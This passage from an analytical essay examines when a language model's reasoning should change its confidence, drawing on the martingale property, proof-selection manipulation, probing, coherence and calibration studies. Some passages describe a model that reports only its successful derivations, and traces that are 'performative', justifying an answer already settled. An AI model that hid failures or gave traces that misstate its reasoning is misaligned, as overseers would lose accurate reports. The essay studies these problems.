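A reasoner can also do this calculation before it starts. With p = 0.5, t = 0.8 and f = 0.1, it should expect to find a derivation with probability 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45. If it fails, the failure is evidence too, because it would probably have succeeded if C had been true. Its confidence should then be

0.5 × 0.2 / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.18.

| Outcome | Probability | New confidence | Product |
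|---|---|---|---|
| Finds a derivation | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| Finds none | 0.55 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Average | | | 0.50 |

The average equals the reasoner's starting confidence. This is the *martingale property*: an agent's expected future confidence must equal its present confidence. It holds for any p, t and f, provided both figures concern the same claim and the agent conditionalizes on whatever happens.

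The property makes sense even without the algebra. If a reasoner trusts its own methods and knows that an hour of thought will leave its confidence at 0.7, it should move to 0.7 now. If expecting a rise gives it no reason to move now, the rise must come from something it doesn't trust, such as Howson's drug.

The martingale property permits large changes in confidence, as long as the possible rises and falls balance when weighted by their probabilities. For a hard problem with t = 0.05 and f = 0.01, the reasoner will find a derivation only 3% of the time, and its confidence will then jump from 0.5 to 0.83. The other 97% of the time, its confidence should drop slightly, to 0.49.

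There is also a limit on how often a model can expect its confidence to rise a long way. A model that is 60% confident about Brazil should put the chance of reaching 95% at no more than about 63%, because even if its confidence fell to zero in every other case, its average final confidence would be 0.95 × 0.63 ≈ 0.60. If it expected to finish at 95% whatever it wrote, it should have been 95% confident before the derivation.

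The average covers both cases where the claim is true and cases where it is false. If C is true, the expected final confidence of the reasoner in the main example is 0.8 × 0.89 + 0.2 × 0.18 = 0.75. If C is false, it is 0.25. So good reasoning should raise average confidence over a set of true claims, and this rise doesn't violate the property.

Now suppose the reasoner raises its confidence to 0.89 when it finds a derivation but stays at 0.5 when it doesn't. Its average confidence after reasoning is 0.45 × 0.89 + 0.55 × 0.5 ≈ 0.68, although only half of the claims are true. Confidence that only ever rises is a sign that the reasoner is counting only its successes, perhaps because it ignores its failures or leaves them out of its report.

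An AI may also keep trying until an attempt succeeds. Suppose it makes up to ten independent attempts and reports only the first success. It will almost always succeed if C is true, but also 65% of the time if C is false, because 1 − 0.9¹⁰ = 0.65. Someone who knows about this policy should raise their confidence in C only from 0.5 to 0.61. If the record showed nine failures before the success, the odds on C would be about 1 to 95,000, even though the derivation could be the same word for word.

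### Choosing which proofs to show

*What Evidence Filtered Evidence?* describes a salesman hired to sell a box that may contain a diamond. By law he can say only true things, but he doesn't have to say everything he knows. He points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds. A buyer who can inspect the box can add up all the signs, good and bad, but one who can't should take into account that the salesman would have kept quiet about a bad sign.

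Mathematical proofs aren't safe from this, even though a theorem is true no matter who chose to show it. The researcher Abram Demski proved that someone who chooses the order of the proofs can drive an agent's confidence up and down as far and as often as they like without showing it anything false. *An Untrollable Mathematician* summarizes the result.

The theorem applies to any agent whose probabilities a program can compute, provided that they respect "and", "or" and "not" and give no theorem a probability of zero. The agent conditionalizes on each theorem it sees. Let x be a claim that it is unsure of. To push x down:

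1. Find a theorem y that the agent doesn't yet recognize as one and thinks has a probability of at most 0.5 if x is true.
2. Show the agent a proof of "x implies y". This is a theorem too, because every claim implies a theorem.
3. The agent deletes the case where x is true and y is false. By the rule for premises given earlier, the odds on x are multiplied by P(y | x), so they fall by at least half.
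4. Repeat with another y.

If each step halves the odds, a claim that starts at a probability of 0.5 falls to 0.33, then 0.2, and after ten steps to about 0.001.

A suitable y always exists. Otherwise, the agent's probabilities given x would be above 0.5 for every theorem and below 0.5 for every theorem's negation. A program could then separate all provable sentences of arithmetic from all refutable ones by comparing those probabilities with 0.5, and logicians have proved that no program can do this.

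A similar method pushes the agent's probability for x up. The person choosing the proofs finds a refutable claim c that the agent considers at least 50% likely if x is false, and proves "c implies x". The agent then rules out the case where c is true and x is false, which cuts the odds against x by at least half.

Mathematicians sometimes have good reason to doubt an axiom because of what it implies. The axiom of choice, a basic assumption in set theory, implies that one can cut a ball into a few pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size. Someone who finds that absurd may reasonably become less confident in the axiom. But someone who collects only the absurd consequences, or only the attractive ones, can end up with too little or too much confidence in it.

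If x can be neither proved nor refuted, the swings can go on forever. If x is provable, they end when the agent sees the proof, but until then it may be almost certain that x is false. Demski later showed, for a closely related kind of agent and an undecidable x, that the person choosing the proofs can drive confidence down without being clever, just by working through every theorem as y. An agent that predicts this sequence is still vulnerable.

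Demski's main concern was that agents might do this to themselves. An agent has to decide what to derive next, and a poor search order could have the same effect as one chosen by an adversary. A language model's reasoning trace might list only true consequences of a claim and still move the model's confidence the wrong way if it leaves out the consequences that point the other way.

### A prior that resists selection

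Sam Eisenstat found a way for an agent to conditionalize on proofs without this weakness. The agent imagines a process that reveals truths one at a time by drawing sentences at random, each with a fixed, nonzero probability. If a sentence contradicts earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not", the process discards it and draws again. The agent's confidence in a sentence is the probability that the process will ever reveal it.

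When the agent sees a proof of a sentence, it conditionalizes on that sentence having come next in the sequence. This differs from conditionalizing only on the sentence being true, because it also accounts for how the agent thinks the sentence was chosen.

Suppose x and "not x" each have a 1% chance of being drawn on any given turn. Until the proofs settle whether x is true, either could still come next, so the agent's confidence in x can't fall below 0.01 or rise above 0.99, no matter which proofs are selected.

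The agent's confidence also settles, even for claims that nobody ever proves or refutes. For any such claim x, there is a large but finite set of sentences that, with probability close to 1, contains everything nature draws before it draws x or "not x". Once the agent has seen all the logical relations it will ever see among those sentences, later proofs hardly change its confidence in x. The final value depends only on which sentences the agent eventually sees, not on their order.

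The protection is weak for most claims. Since the chances of being drawn add up to 1, at most 100 sentences can have a chance of 1% or more. If a sentence has a one-in-a-million chance, its probability can still range from 0.000001 to 0.999999. Logical induction also resists this kind of manipulation, but it does not update its probabilities by simple conditionalization.

The agent also never learns that someone is choosing the proofs. After a thousand theorems that all count against x, it still expects nature to draw the next one from the same list. A buyer who had heard the salesman praise a thousand boxes would have realized by then that the salesman never mentions a bad sign.

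## What does a language model already know before it reasons?

How far a derivation should move a model's confidence depends on what the model had before it started. The Brazil model, which gives 60% at first, might already know that exactly two of Brazil's neighbours have a Pacific coast in any of three senses:

- It stores the premises. If a user asks about the countries one at a time, it gets every border and every coast right.
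- The answer is decodable. A probe can recover "two" from the model's activations before the model has written any reasoning.
- It gives the answer when a user asks for it directly, with no reasoning first.

A model can meet one of these conditions without the others, and what reasoning adds depends on which it meets. If the model only stores the premises, it has to combine them. If its activations already contain the answer, it may only have to extract it. If it would have answered "two" immediately with 95% confidence, it gains little from a page of reasoning except a check for slips.

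### Available for one task but not another

Elga and Rayo (2019), in *Fragmentation and information access*, use reverse phone books to show that the same information can be easy to find for one purpose and very hard to find for another. These books, which computer hackers prized in the early 1980s, list the same names and numbers as an ordinary phone book but in order of number. Someone who has only the ordinary book may have to go through hundreds of pages to learn whose number is 545-3899.

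What people can recall also depends on the question they are asked. Elga and Rayo imagine Jack, whose neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H. If someone asks Jack how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he says at once that she lives in 23-H. But if someone asks him who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name. Similarly, people who can spell "dreamt" may still struggle to think of an English word that ends in "mt".

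Elga and Rayo therefore describe a mind with an *access table*, which lists the information that is available under each condition. Part of the table for the Brazil model might look like this:

| Condition | What is available |
|---|---|
| A user asks whether Ecuador borders Brazil | It does not |
| A user asks which ocean Peru touches | The Pacific |
| A user asks for the count and wants an immediate answer | Two, with 60% confidence |
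| A user asks for the count, and the model has listed all nine countries | Two, with 95% confidence |

Writing out the list moves the model from the third row to the fourth. Elga and Rayo doubt that people who solve the "dreamt" puzzle acquire any new information. On their view, the model wouldn't acquire any either, because it already had the information and the list made it available for a new purpose.

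Eells described an agent that must recognize simple logical facts but may be unsure of complicated ones. Elga and Rayo (2021), in *Fragmentation and logical omniscience*, explain why one set of probabilities isn't enough for such an agent. A long proof can consist entirely of simple steps. If A₁ is no more probable than A₂, A₂ no more probable than A₃, and so on, then A₁ is no more probable than the last line, however surprising that line is. So if an agent with a single set of probabilities gets every simple step right, it gets the whole proof right. Elga and Rayo instead give the agent a separate, coherent set of probabilities for each condition. As its attention shifts during a train of thought, new obvious consequences become available to it.

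The access table describes the Brazil case well, but it doesn't show which row to trust. In one of Elga and Rayo's examples, a witness confidently picks thin, bearded men out of line-ups and, with equal confidence, helps a police artist draw a fat man with no beard. The table records this conflict exactly but gives no reason to prefer the line-up to the sketch. Similarly, a model's answer after reasoning isn't better than its immediate answer merely because it came later.

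Schwarz thinks that modelling a mind as a set of fragments is still too crude. A poor chess player who walks into a checkmate knows every move the opponent could make, and can easily combine two or three of those facts, but not seven or eight. Fragmentation doesn't explain where that limit falls. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* distinguishes fragmentation from a rival explanation, in which a thinker has a single body of beliefs but a limited ability to process the representations that carry them. Experimenters can measure a language model's limit whichever explanation is right.

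### Facts learned in one direction

Language models have a problem similar to Jack's. In 2023 Lukas Berglund and colleagues reported that models trained on sentences of the form "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", and called this the *reversal curse*. That description is slightly imprecise because, as *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out, swapping the names doesn't always produce a valid inverse. If Alice's father is Bob, it doesn't follow that Bob's father is Alice, so a fair test is to ask the model who Bob's child is.

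A wrong answer to a reversed question could mean that the model lacks the fact or that it has the fact but can't recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, separated the two using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave a model the text that leads up to a fact and had it, without reasoning, complete the sentence or answer a question in that context. A fact counted as stored if the model succeeded at either task in more than half of the gradable attempts. They then asked two differently worded questions in each direction, and the fact counted as known only if the model passed all four.

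GPT-5 and Gemini 3 stored 95–98% of the facts but could not recall 25–33% of them without reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model stored but did not know directly. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to produce the answer, but no harder when it had to choose from a list. For example, a model might answer correctly when asked where Oasis played its first gig, fail to name the band that played its first gig at that club, and still pick Oasis out of four options.

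The storage test may overstate how many facts a model has stored, because the text before a fact averages more than 100 words and could help the model guess. Calderon and colleagues tried to exclude guessable facts, but no behavioural test can rule out guessing completely. Even if the true storage figures are somewhat lower, the difference between producing and recognizing the same answer is good evidence that much of the failure comes from difficulty accessing stored facts.

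The problem seems to come from the order in which models process text. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reports controlled experiments in which models failed on reversed facts even though they had learned inverse relations. Training on both orders made forward and reverse accuracy nearly identical. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) raised a one-billion-parameter model's success rate on reversed facts from near zero to 50% by changing its training data. So the reversal curse is avoidable in these models, but a model that has it can have high confidence in a fact in one direction and low confidence in the other.

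### Facts that have to be combined

*Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* includes the two-step question "Which element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" To answer it, a model needs to know that Tesla died at 86 and that element 86 is radon. If it has to answer immediately, it must find the first fact and use it to look up the second without writing anything down.

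*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) reports tests of whether models, including GPT-4o, could combine two facts without written reasoning. Researchers fine-tuned the models on invented facts so that they could not have memorized the combined answer. The models failed when both facts were invented, though they sometimes succeeded when one was real. Later models do better on real facts. Without written reasoning, Gemini 3 Pro correctly answered 60% of two-step questions and 34% of three-step questions, compared with 31% and 7% for Claude Opus 4.

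*ImplicitHop* (2026) shows how quickly this ability runs out. With reasoning switched off, versions of DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron answered questions built from facts that they all knew:

| Where the facts were | Steps | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| In memory | 2 | 37–64% |
| In memory | 4 or more | 12% or less |
| In the prompt, under invented names | up to 3 | 94% or more |
| In the prompt, under invented names | 6 | 29% for Kimi, chance level for the others |

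These models show the limit that Schwarz noticed in chess players, and it depends on whether the facts are on a page or in memory as well as on how many there are. The same models that combined three facts from a page almost perfectly often failed to combine two from memory.

Making models bigger improves two-step reasoning only slowly. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that, in a comparison of model designs, two-step reasoning about birth years began to appear only in the largest training runs, with eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens. Those models got about half of the questions right, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when 500 tokens of background text were added to the prompt.

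One reason, according to *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026), may be that a model often retrieves the linking fact (Tesla's age, in the example) but its higher layers then fail to use it. A model that writes "86" in its reasoning trace avoids this problem, because the number becomes part of the input and passes through every layer again. In such a case the model has gained no fact from outside, but it couldn't have given the answer before.

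### Can computing add information?

Sometimes a model benefits from extra processing even when the text it produces is meaningless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) studied mostly single-step factual questions, which need no derivation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning trace with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy was 26.2% on one set of questions, up from 20.6% with reasoning off, and 55.4% on another, up from 45.7%. Writing the phrase only once helped less, so the gain doesn't come merely from switching on reasoning mode. Each extra token lets the network do more computation before it answers.

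Filler never matched real reasoning, however, and on the first set of questions it became less useful beyond about 2,000 tokens. Most of the remaining benefit of reasoning came from related facts that the model recalled along the way. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts from the reasoning traces, removed any statement of the answer, and gave the list to the model with reasoning off. This recovered most of the improvement. Recalling facts this way is risky, because traces containing invented facts were more likely to end in a wrong answer.

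It is odd that meaningless filler should help, because classical information theory says that processing cannot create information. Suppose Y is the result of some computation on X. The *data processing inequality* says that Y contains no more information about any subject W than X did:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W).

The Brazil model computes its page of reasoning from the question and its weights, with some randomness in the choice of words. By this measure, the page can't contain any information about South America that wasn't already in the question and weights.

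In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) object that the classical measures assume an observer with unlimited computing power. Such an observer could work out from the rules of chess and the training algorithm anything it might learn from the chess program AlphaZero, but human players learned a good deal from the program.

Their alternative starts with an observer who has a limited time, T. The observer wants the shortest description of some data X, in two parts. The first part is a program P that assigns probabilities to possible data, and its length is |P| bits. The second is the code that singles out the actual data given those probabilities, which takes log₂ 1/P(X) bits. Among all programs that run within the time limit, let P* be the one that makes the expected total shortest:

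P* = the P that minimizes |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)].

The *epiplexity* of X is |P*|, the length of that program. It measures how much structure the observer can extract. The *time-bounded entropy* is E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], which measures how much remains unpredictable.

Computation can increase both entropy and epiplexity for an observer with limited computing power. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that no fast program can distinguish from a random one. To an observer with unlimited computing power, the string contains only as much information as the seed. If secure generators exist, as cryptographers assume, a limited observer finds nearly every bit unpredictable. The generator therefore adds entropy for the limited observer but almost no epiplexity, because the string has no structure that observer can learn.

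Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the result of running three simple rules for 48 steps on a row of 64 black or white cells. The rules are almost equally short, but only one produced patterns with high epiplexity. The models kept learning these complex patterns as training continued, whereas they quickly learned the repetitive patterns from another rule and never learned the apparent noise from the third.

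So a limited reasoner can gain something from computation alone, and the classical inequality is no reason to dismiss the Brazil model's page of reasoning. But epiplexity can't be used to check whether 95% is the right confidence afterwards. It measures, in bits, how much an observer can learn from a dataset, whereas confidence is a probability for one claim. It also concerns structure that training puts into a model's weights, which stay fixed while the model writes a trace. A dataset with high epiplexity can also contain falsehoods.

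Some functions seem easy to compute but very hard to reverse, such as multiplying two large primes. Finzi and colleagues also prove that if such one-way functions exist, no fast probability model that fits the easy direction can satisfy Bayes' theorem. Roughly, to satisfy it, a model that is certain what product each pair of primes gives would have to be just as certain which primes produced a given product, which would require factoring the number. Some incoherence may therefore be unavoidable for any reasoner with limited time.

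### Decoding the answer early

If a model's activations already contain the answer, its reasoning trace may only be reaching the same answer later. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, using four-option multiple-choice questions from two sources. MMLU-Redux covers 57 subjects and mostly requires recall. GPQA-Diamond contains 198 graduate-level science questions that usually need several steps.

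They stopped each trace at many points and tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

- A probe looked at the activations up to that point. Boppana and colleagues had trained it on other MMLU questions.
- A forced answer came from the model itself, when a prompt told it to choose immediately.
- A monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read only the text so far and either named the answer that the model had settled on or said that it couldn't tell.

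On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final choice with high accuracy almost from the first word, long before the monitor could. On GPQA-Diamond, all three began near chance and improved together. Boppana and colleagues compared how steeply the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the trace, and averaged the gap between the two slopes. A gap near zero means that the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations at the same rate.

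| Model and questions | Probe against monitor | Forced answer against monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA-Diamond | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA-Diamond | 0.227 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for DeepSeek-R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS, so the division between recall and real reasoning is clearer in some models than in others. It also depends on model size. For the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe began near chance even on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace, so one model may have to work out an answer that another can recall.

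Boppana and colleagues call reasoning *performative* when the model has settled on an answer but keeps writing as if it had not. In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was given a multiple-choice question about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in one option was above 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Reasoning mattered in another case, a question about Python 3. The probe's confidence rose to 90% for an answer that fits Python 2. At step 38 the model wrote about the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe switched to another option.

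Backtracking, reconsideration and stated realizations are a useful sign that the answer was not yet settled. On MMLU, they appeared about 0.045 times per step in DeepSeek-R1's ordinary traces, but only 0.020 times per step in traces where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout. Their timing is less informative, because Boppana and colleagues found that they did not consistently come before or after changes in the probe's confidence.

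### Does decodable mean believed?

The results depend partly on the decoder. Simple linear probes, which use the activations for one token, did little better than chance. The successful probes used a learned weighting to pool activations from the whole text so far. This matters because a powerful enough decoder can extract information that the model can't use. A computer program could produce the reverse phone book from the ordinary one in a second, but this wouldn't help a hacker who has only the paper copy.

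The forced answers reduce this worry, since the model does use the information there. They fill in one row of an access table by showing that the answer is available when a prompt requires it. To decide whether a person believes something, Elga and Rayo prefer to ask whether the access table predicts enough of the behaviour people would expect from someone with that belief. They don't attribute the belief just because the information is available under some condition.

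By this standard, it is reasonable to claim that DeepSeek-R1 already believed its answer to many MMLU questions. The probe and the forced answer both predict the final choice, and the rest of the trace makes little difference. Boppana and colleagues could stop a trace as soon as the probe reached 95%, which used 68% fewer tokens and kept 97% of the model's accuracy. The claim is much weaker for the Python question, where the decodable answer was only provisional.

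Boppana and colleagues also trained their probe to predict the model's eventual answer, whether or not it was right. The probe could decode a fixed misconception about Ecuador just as easily. Decoding an answer early is evidence that the model had already settled on it, but it is evidence that the model knew the truth only if its early answers tend to be correct. If the model settles on an answer before the reasoning trace begins, the trace may merely justify it.

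### Do a model's probabilities fit together?

Researchers can check whether a model's probabilities for related claims are coherent with each other, instead of looking for a single answer inside the model. If the probabilities are coherent, deriving one claim from another would not change them, as the standard theory requires.

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, tested this by asking 15 models to forecast share prices. They gave each model 60 days of returns for a stock and asked, in separate sessions, how likely the next day's return was to be in each of various ranges. They then calculated the largest profit per dollar staked that someone betting against the model could guarantee. One set of answers gave 40.00% to a small fall, 38.33% to a small rise, and 81.67% to one or the other, although the first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bet a third of a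 dollar on each of the first two, and a third against the last, would win about 1.1 cents whatever happened.

The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS 120B to about 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. The models differed far less in accuracy, with Brier scores between 0.197 and 0.216. Questions that linked two stocks or several days made the forecasts less coherent, and irrelevant details in the prompt could increase the guaranteed profit tenfold.

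*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tested whether models obey the *law of total probability*. Suppose a model judges from a news source's track record that the source has a 70% chance of being careful. It gives a report a probability of 90% if the source is careful and 50% if it is careless. The report should then have a probability of 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.78. If the model says 70% when asked directly, that answer is inconsistent with its other probabilities.

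Potash put the questions to seven models in separate conversations and measured the disagreement in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds. A gap of 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points near 50%, and the gap between 70% and 78% is 0.42. He also repeated some questions in three wordings to distinguish persistent disagreements from fluctuations in the answers.

| Model | Average gap | Persistent gap | Reasoning tokens per answer |
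|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | 400 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 500 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | 16,900 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 7,200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | 4,400 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 6,700 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 1,100 |

The persistent gap can exceed the average one because Potash calculated it on a subset of the questions, using a method that gives large gaps extra weight. In the synthetic problems, the gaps nearly vanished when the prompt stated every number and the model only had to calculate. They were largest when a claim had several linked parts and the evidence was in words such as "usually". Models that reasoned longer were not more coherent, and a given model was not more coherent when it reasoned longer about the same question.

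In both studies the models could reason before each answer, so the results show how well separate conclusions fit together but provide little direct evidence of a model's confidence before any reasoning. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, came closer to measuring that confidence by reading the probability that small models gave to an affirmative answer. These probabilities were nearly coherent when the question format stayed the same. When the format changed, or when the models were asked about both a claim and its negation, someone betting against their probabilities could guarantee a profit of up to 15 cents per dollar staked.

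Dragonevskiy argues that ordinary training produces some of this incoherence. Half of a model's training text might come from authors who assert a claim and half from authors who deny it, with the two groups tending to write in different styles. A perfect predictor of that text might then give the claim 60% after a prompt in one style and 40% after a prompt in the other. Someone could sell the model a bet that pays $1 if the claim is true for 60 cents, buy it back for 40, and make 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Each figure is a sensible prediction of what such an author would write, but the style a user chooses isn't evidence about whether the claim is true.

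In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) measured a reasoning model's confidence by the agreement among 16 sampled answers. They tested it on two-step questions, then on the second step alone, with the answer to the first supplied. The model was less confident on the second step alone 31% of the time, although that was the easier question. This figure is not a reliable measure of incoherence, because some of these cases may be sampling noise and others may be reasonable. A model that is sure of a wrong answer to the first step can be confident about the whole question, then reasonably become less confident when it is given the right answer.

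Even so, the evidence shows that many models hold probabilities that can't all be right together. A derivation can make them consistent, but it can also make them less accurate. Potash found that when Gemini's direct answer was far from the figure calculated from the parts, the calculated figure was closer to the truth 64% of the time. For Claude Haiku and DeepSeek, the direct answers had the smaller average error, and revising them to fit the parts would usually have made them worse.

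## When does reasoning make a model's confidence more accurate?

Calibration experiments compare a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. The most informative ones use simple recall questions, where reasoning barely changes the number of correct answers. If reasoning makes the model's confidence more accurate on these questions, the improvement can't come just from answering more of them correctly.

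### Questions of recall

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with instruction-following counterparts that do not write long reasoning traces. All the models had about 32 billion parameters and answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets. Two sets, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, mostly test recall. The other four contain harder multiple-choice questions, half of them in mathematics. Each model had to reason about the question, then about how sure it was, and finally state its confidence by choosing one of ten grades.

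Yoon and colleagues report that the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of the 36 combinations of model and question set. Their full results contain one more exception, a slightly higher calibration error for R1-Distill-Qwen on one of the mathematics sets. Two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, also have identical figures in every column of the main results, which looks like a copying error. These are the recall results for two pairs that the problem doesn't affect:

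| Questions | Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.718 | 0.129 | 0.769 |
| TriviaQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-4 | 0.814 | 0.084 | 0.675 |
| TriviaQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.824 | 0.029 | 0.777 |
| NonambigQA | Qwen2.5-Instruct | 0.517 | 0.297 | 0.720 |
| NonambigQA | R1-Distill-Qwen (reasoning) | 0.491 | 0.195 | 0.749 |
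| NonambigQA | GLM-4 | 0.640 | 0.246 | 0.643 |
| NonambigQA | GLM-Z1 (reasoning) | 0.570 | 0.209 | 0.721 |

On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was less than one percentage point more accurate than Qwen2.5-Instruct, but its calibration error was a third as large. On NonambigQA, both reasoning models got fewer answers right but had more accurate confidence.

Much of the improvement in the Qwen pair came from a general drop in confidence. Qwen2.5-Instruct put more than 80% of its TriviaQA answers in the two highest confidence grades, although only 72% were right. R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range of grades. AUROC, which doesn't depend on the overall level of confidence, barely rose. Subtracting a fixed amount from each of Qwen2.5-Instruct's confidence figures might have produced much of the same improvement. The GLM pair is better evidence that reasoning helps, because GLM-Z1 was also much better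 at assigning higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

The format in which a model reports its confidence also matters. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a plain number instead of a grade, the two Qwen models had similar calibration errors on TriviaQA (0.184 with reasoning, 0.195 without). On NonambigQA, both reasoning models in the table now had larger calibration errors than their non-reasoning counterparts. But the reasoning models still had higher AUROC in all four comparisons, so their advantage in ranking correct answers above incorrect ones is more robust than their advantage in calibration.

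### What happens along the way

The models in each pair differ in their training as well as in the traces they write. To isolate the trace's effect, Yoon and colleagues tested each model separately, stopping its reasoning after each tenth of the trace and making it give an answer and a confidence grade.

In one example, R1-Distill-Qwen is asked which Athenian reformer set up the council of 500. It answers "Cleisthenes" wherever its reasoning trace stops, so every confidence reading is for the same answer. Its confidence rises when it recalls that Cleisthenes created the council, falls when Pericles comes up as an alternative, and rises again when it rules Pericles out. Each change is in the direction the recalled fact supports, although the model receives no new facts from outside.

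The averages improved similarly. GLM-Z1's calibration error on TriviaQA fell by about 0.016 and its AUROC rose by about 0.026 with each further tenth of the trace. The models without reasoning training showed no steady improvement, and some got worse. On NonambigQA, their Brier scores were best before they had written any reasoning.

Next, Yoon and colleagues had another model, GPT-4.1, cut particular kinds of text from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, and gave it back the edited versions. They also tested it without the part where it assesses its own confidence, and with no trace. The results on TriviaQA were:

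| Trace | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.727 | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the assessment of its own confidence | 0.722 | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.726 | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Only the steps that support the final answer | 0.731 | 0.161 | 0.734 |
| None | 0.697 | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Removing the alternatives and second thoughts from the reasoning trace left accuracy almost unchanged but made calibration error as large as it was with no trace. A trace that includes only the steps supporting the answer looks much the same whether the answer is right or wrong, so it should hardly change anyone's confidence.

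In the row without hedging phrases, GPT-4.1 removed only the expressions of doubt from the trace and kept the steps, yet the tested model became overconfident. Some of the original calibration must therefore have depended on the trace's tone. The model's confidence still separated right answers from wrong ones, and its AUROC rose, but it gave nearly all its answers a confidence of either 65% or 95%.

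Models without reasoning training can also become better calibrated. When Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill-Qwen's traces in the prompt as examples, GLM-4's calibration error on TriviaQA fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 0.783 to 0.800. The weights stayed the same, so the change must have come from the text in the model's context. More text does not always help, however, since adding "Wait," to the end of a trace to make a reasoning model continue did not reliably improve its calibration.

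Other researchers found less benefit for recall. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) reports that models trained only to imitate reasoning traces are often worse calibrated on factual questions than ordinary instruction-following models, and that reinforcement learning partly reduces the problem. This conflicts with the good TriviaQA results for R1-Distill-Qwen, which was trained only to imitate such traces. The two studies may have asked for confidence in different ways, and the test with plain numbers showed that this can matter a great deal.

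### How much of the change was predictable?

In *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, Kale (2026) asked seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, how likely they were to answer a question correctly. The models then answered and stated their confidence again. The second figure was usually more accurate, with modest gains that were largest in mathematics and smaller for recall.

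Kale also trained probes on the activations of five open models to predict whether their answers were right. For recall, the probes' average AUROC was 0.70 before the model answered and 0.76 afterwards. Kale then trained another predictor on only the earlier activations to predict the later probe's output. It reached 0.73, so part of the later probe's advantage was available before the model answered.

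By the martingale property, the predictable part of the change in confidence only corrects the earlier estimate, so anything the model learned by answering must be in the rest. Kale estimates that the predictor recovered 66% of the gain in AUROC for recall but only 32% for mathematics. This fits the idea that a model learns more by calculating than by recalling. However, the predictor was trained on many graded answers, so the model itself might not have been able to predict as much of the change.

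If a model's confidence before reasoning were reliable, the model could skip reasoning whenever it was already sure. *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on seven question sets. The models first answered directly, and reasoned only if their confidence in that answer was low. This preserved accuracy while avoiding 25–30% of the reasoning traces.

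No measure of confidence worked for every model when choosing which questions to reason about. With GPT-OSS-20B, stated confidence often did worse than choosing at random. With Qwen3-32B, the best measure was the probability the model assigned to "True" when asked whether its answer was correct. With Qwen3-8B, no measure consistently beat chance. *Read Your Own Mind* (2025) advises users to allow a model enough computation before trusting its stated confidence.

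### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers usually train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of output that earn a high reward more likely. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the model loses nothing by guessing or claiming to be certain.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a penalty based on the Brier score. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Let c be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and let q be the model's stated confidence. Then

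reward = c − (q − c)².

Suppose an answer has probability p of being right. The expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²].

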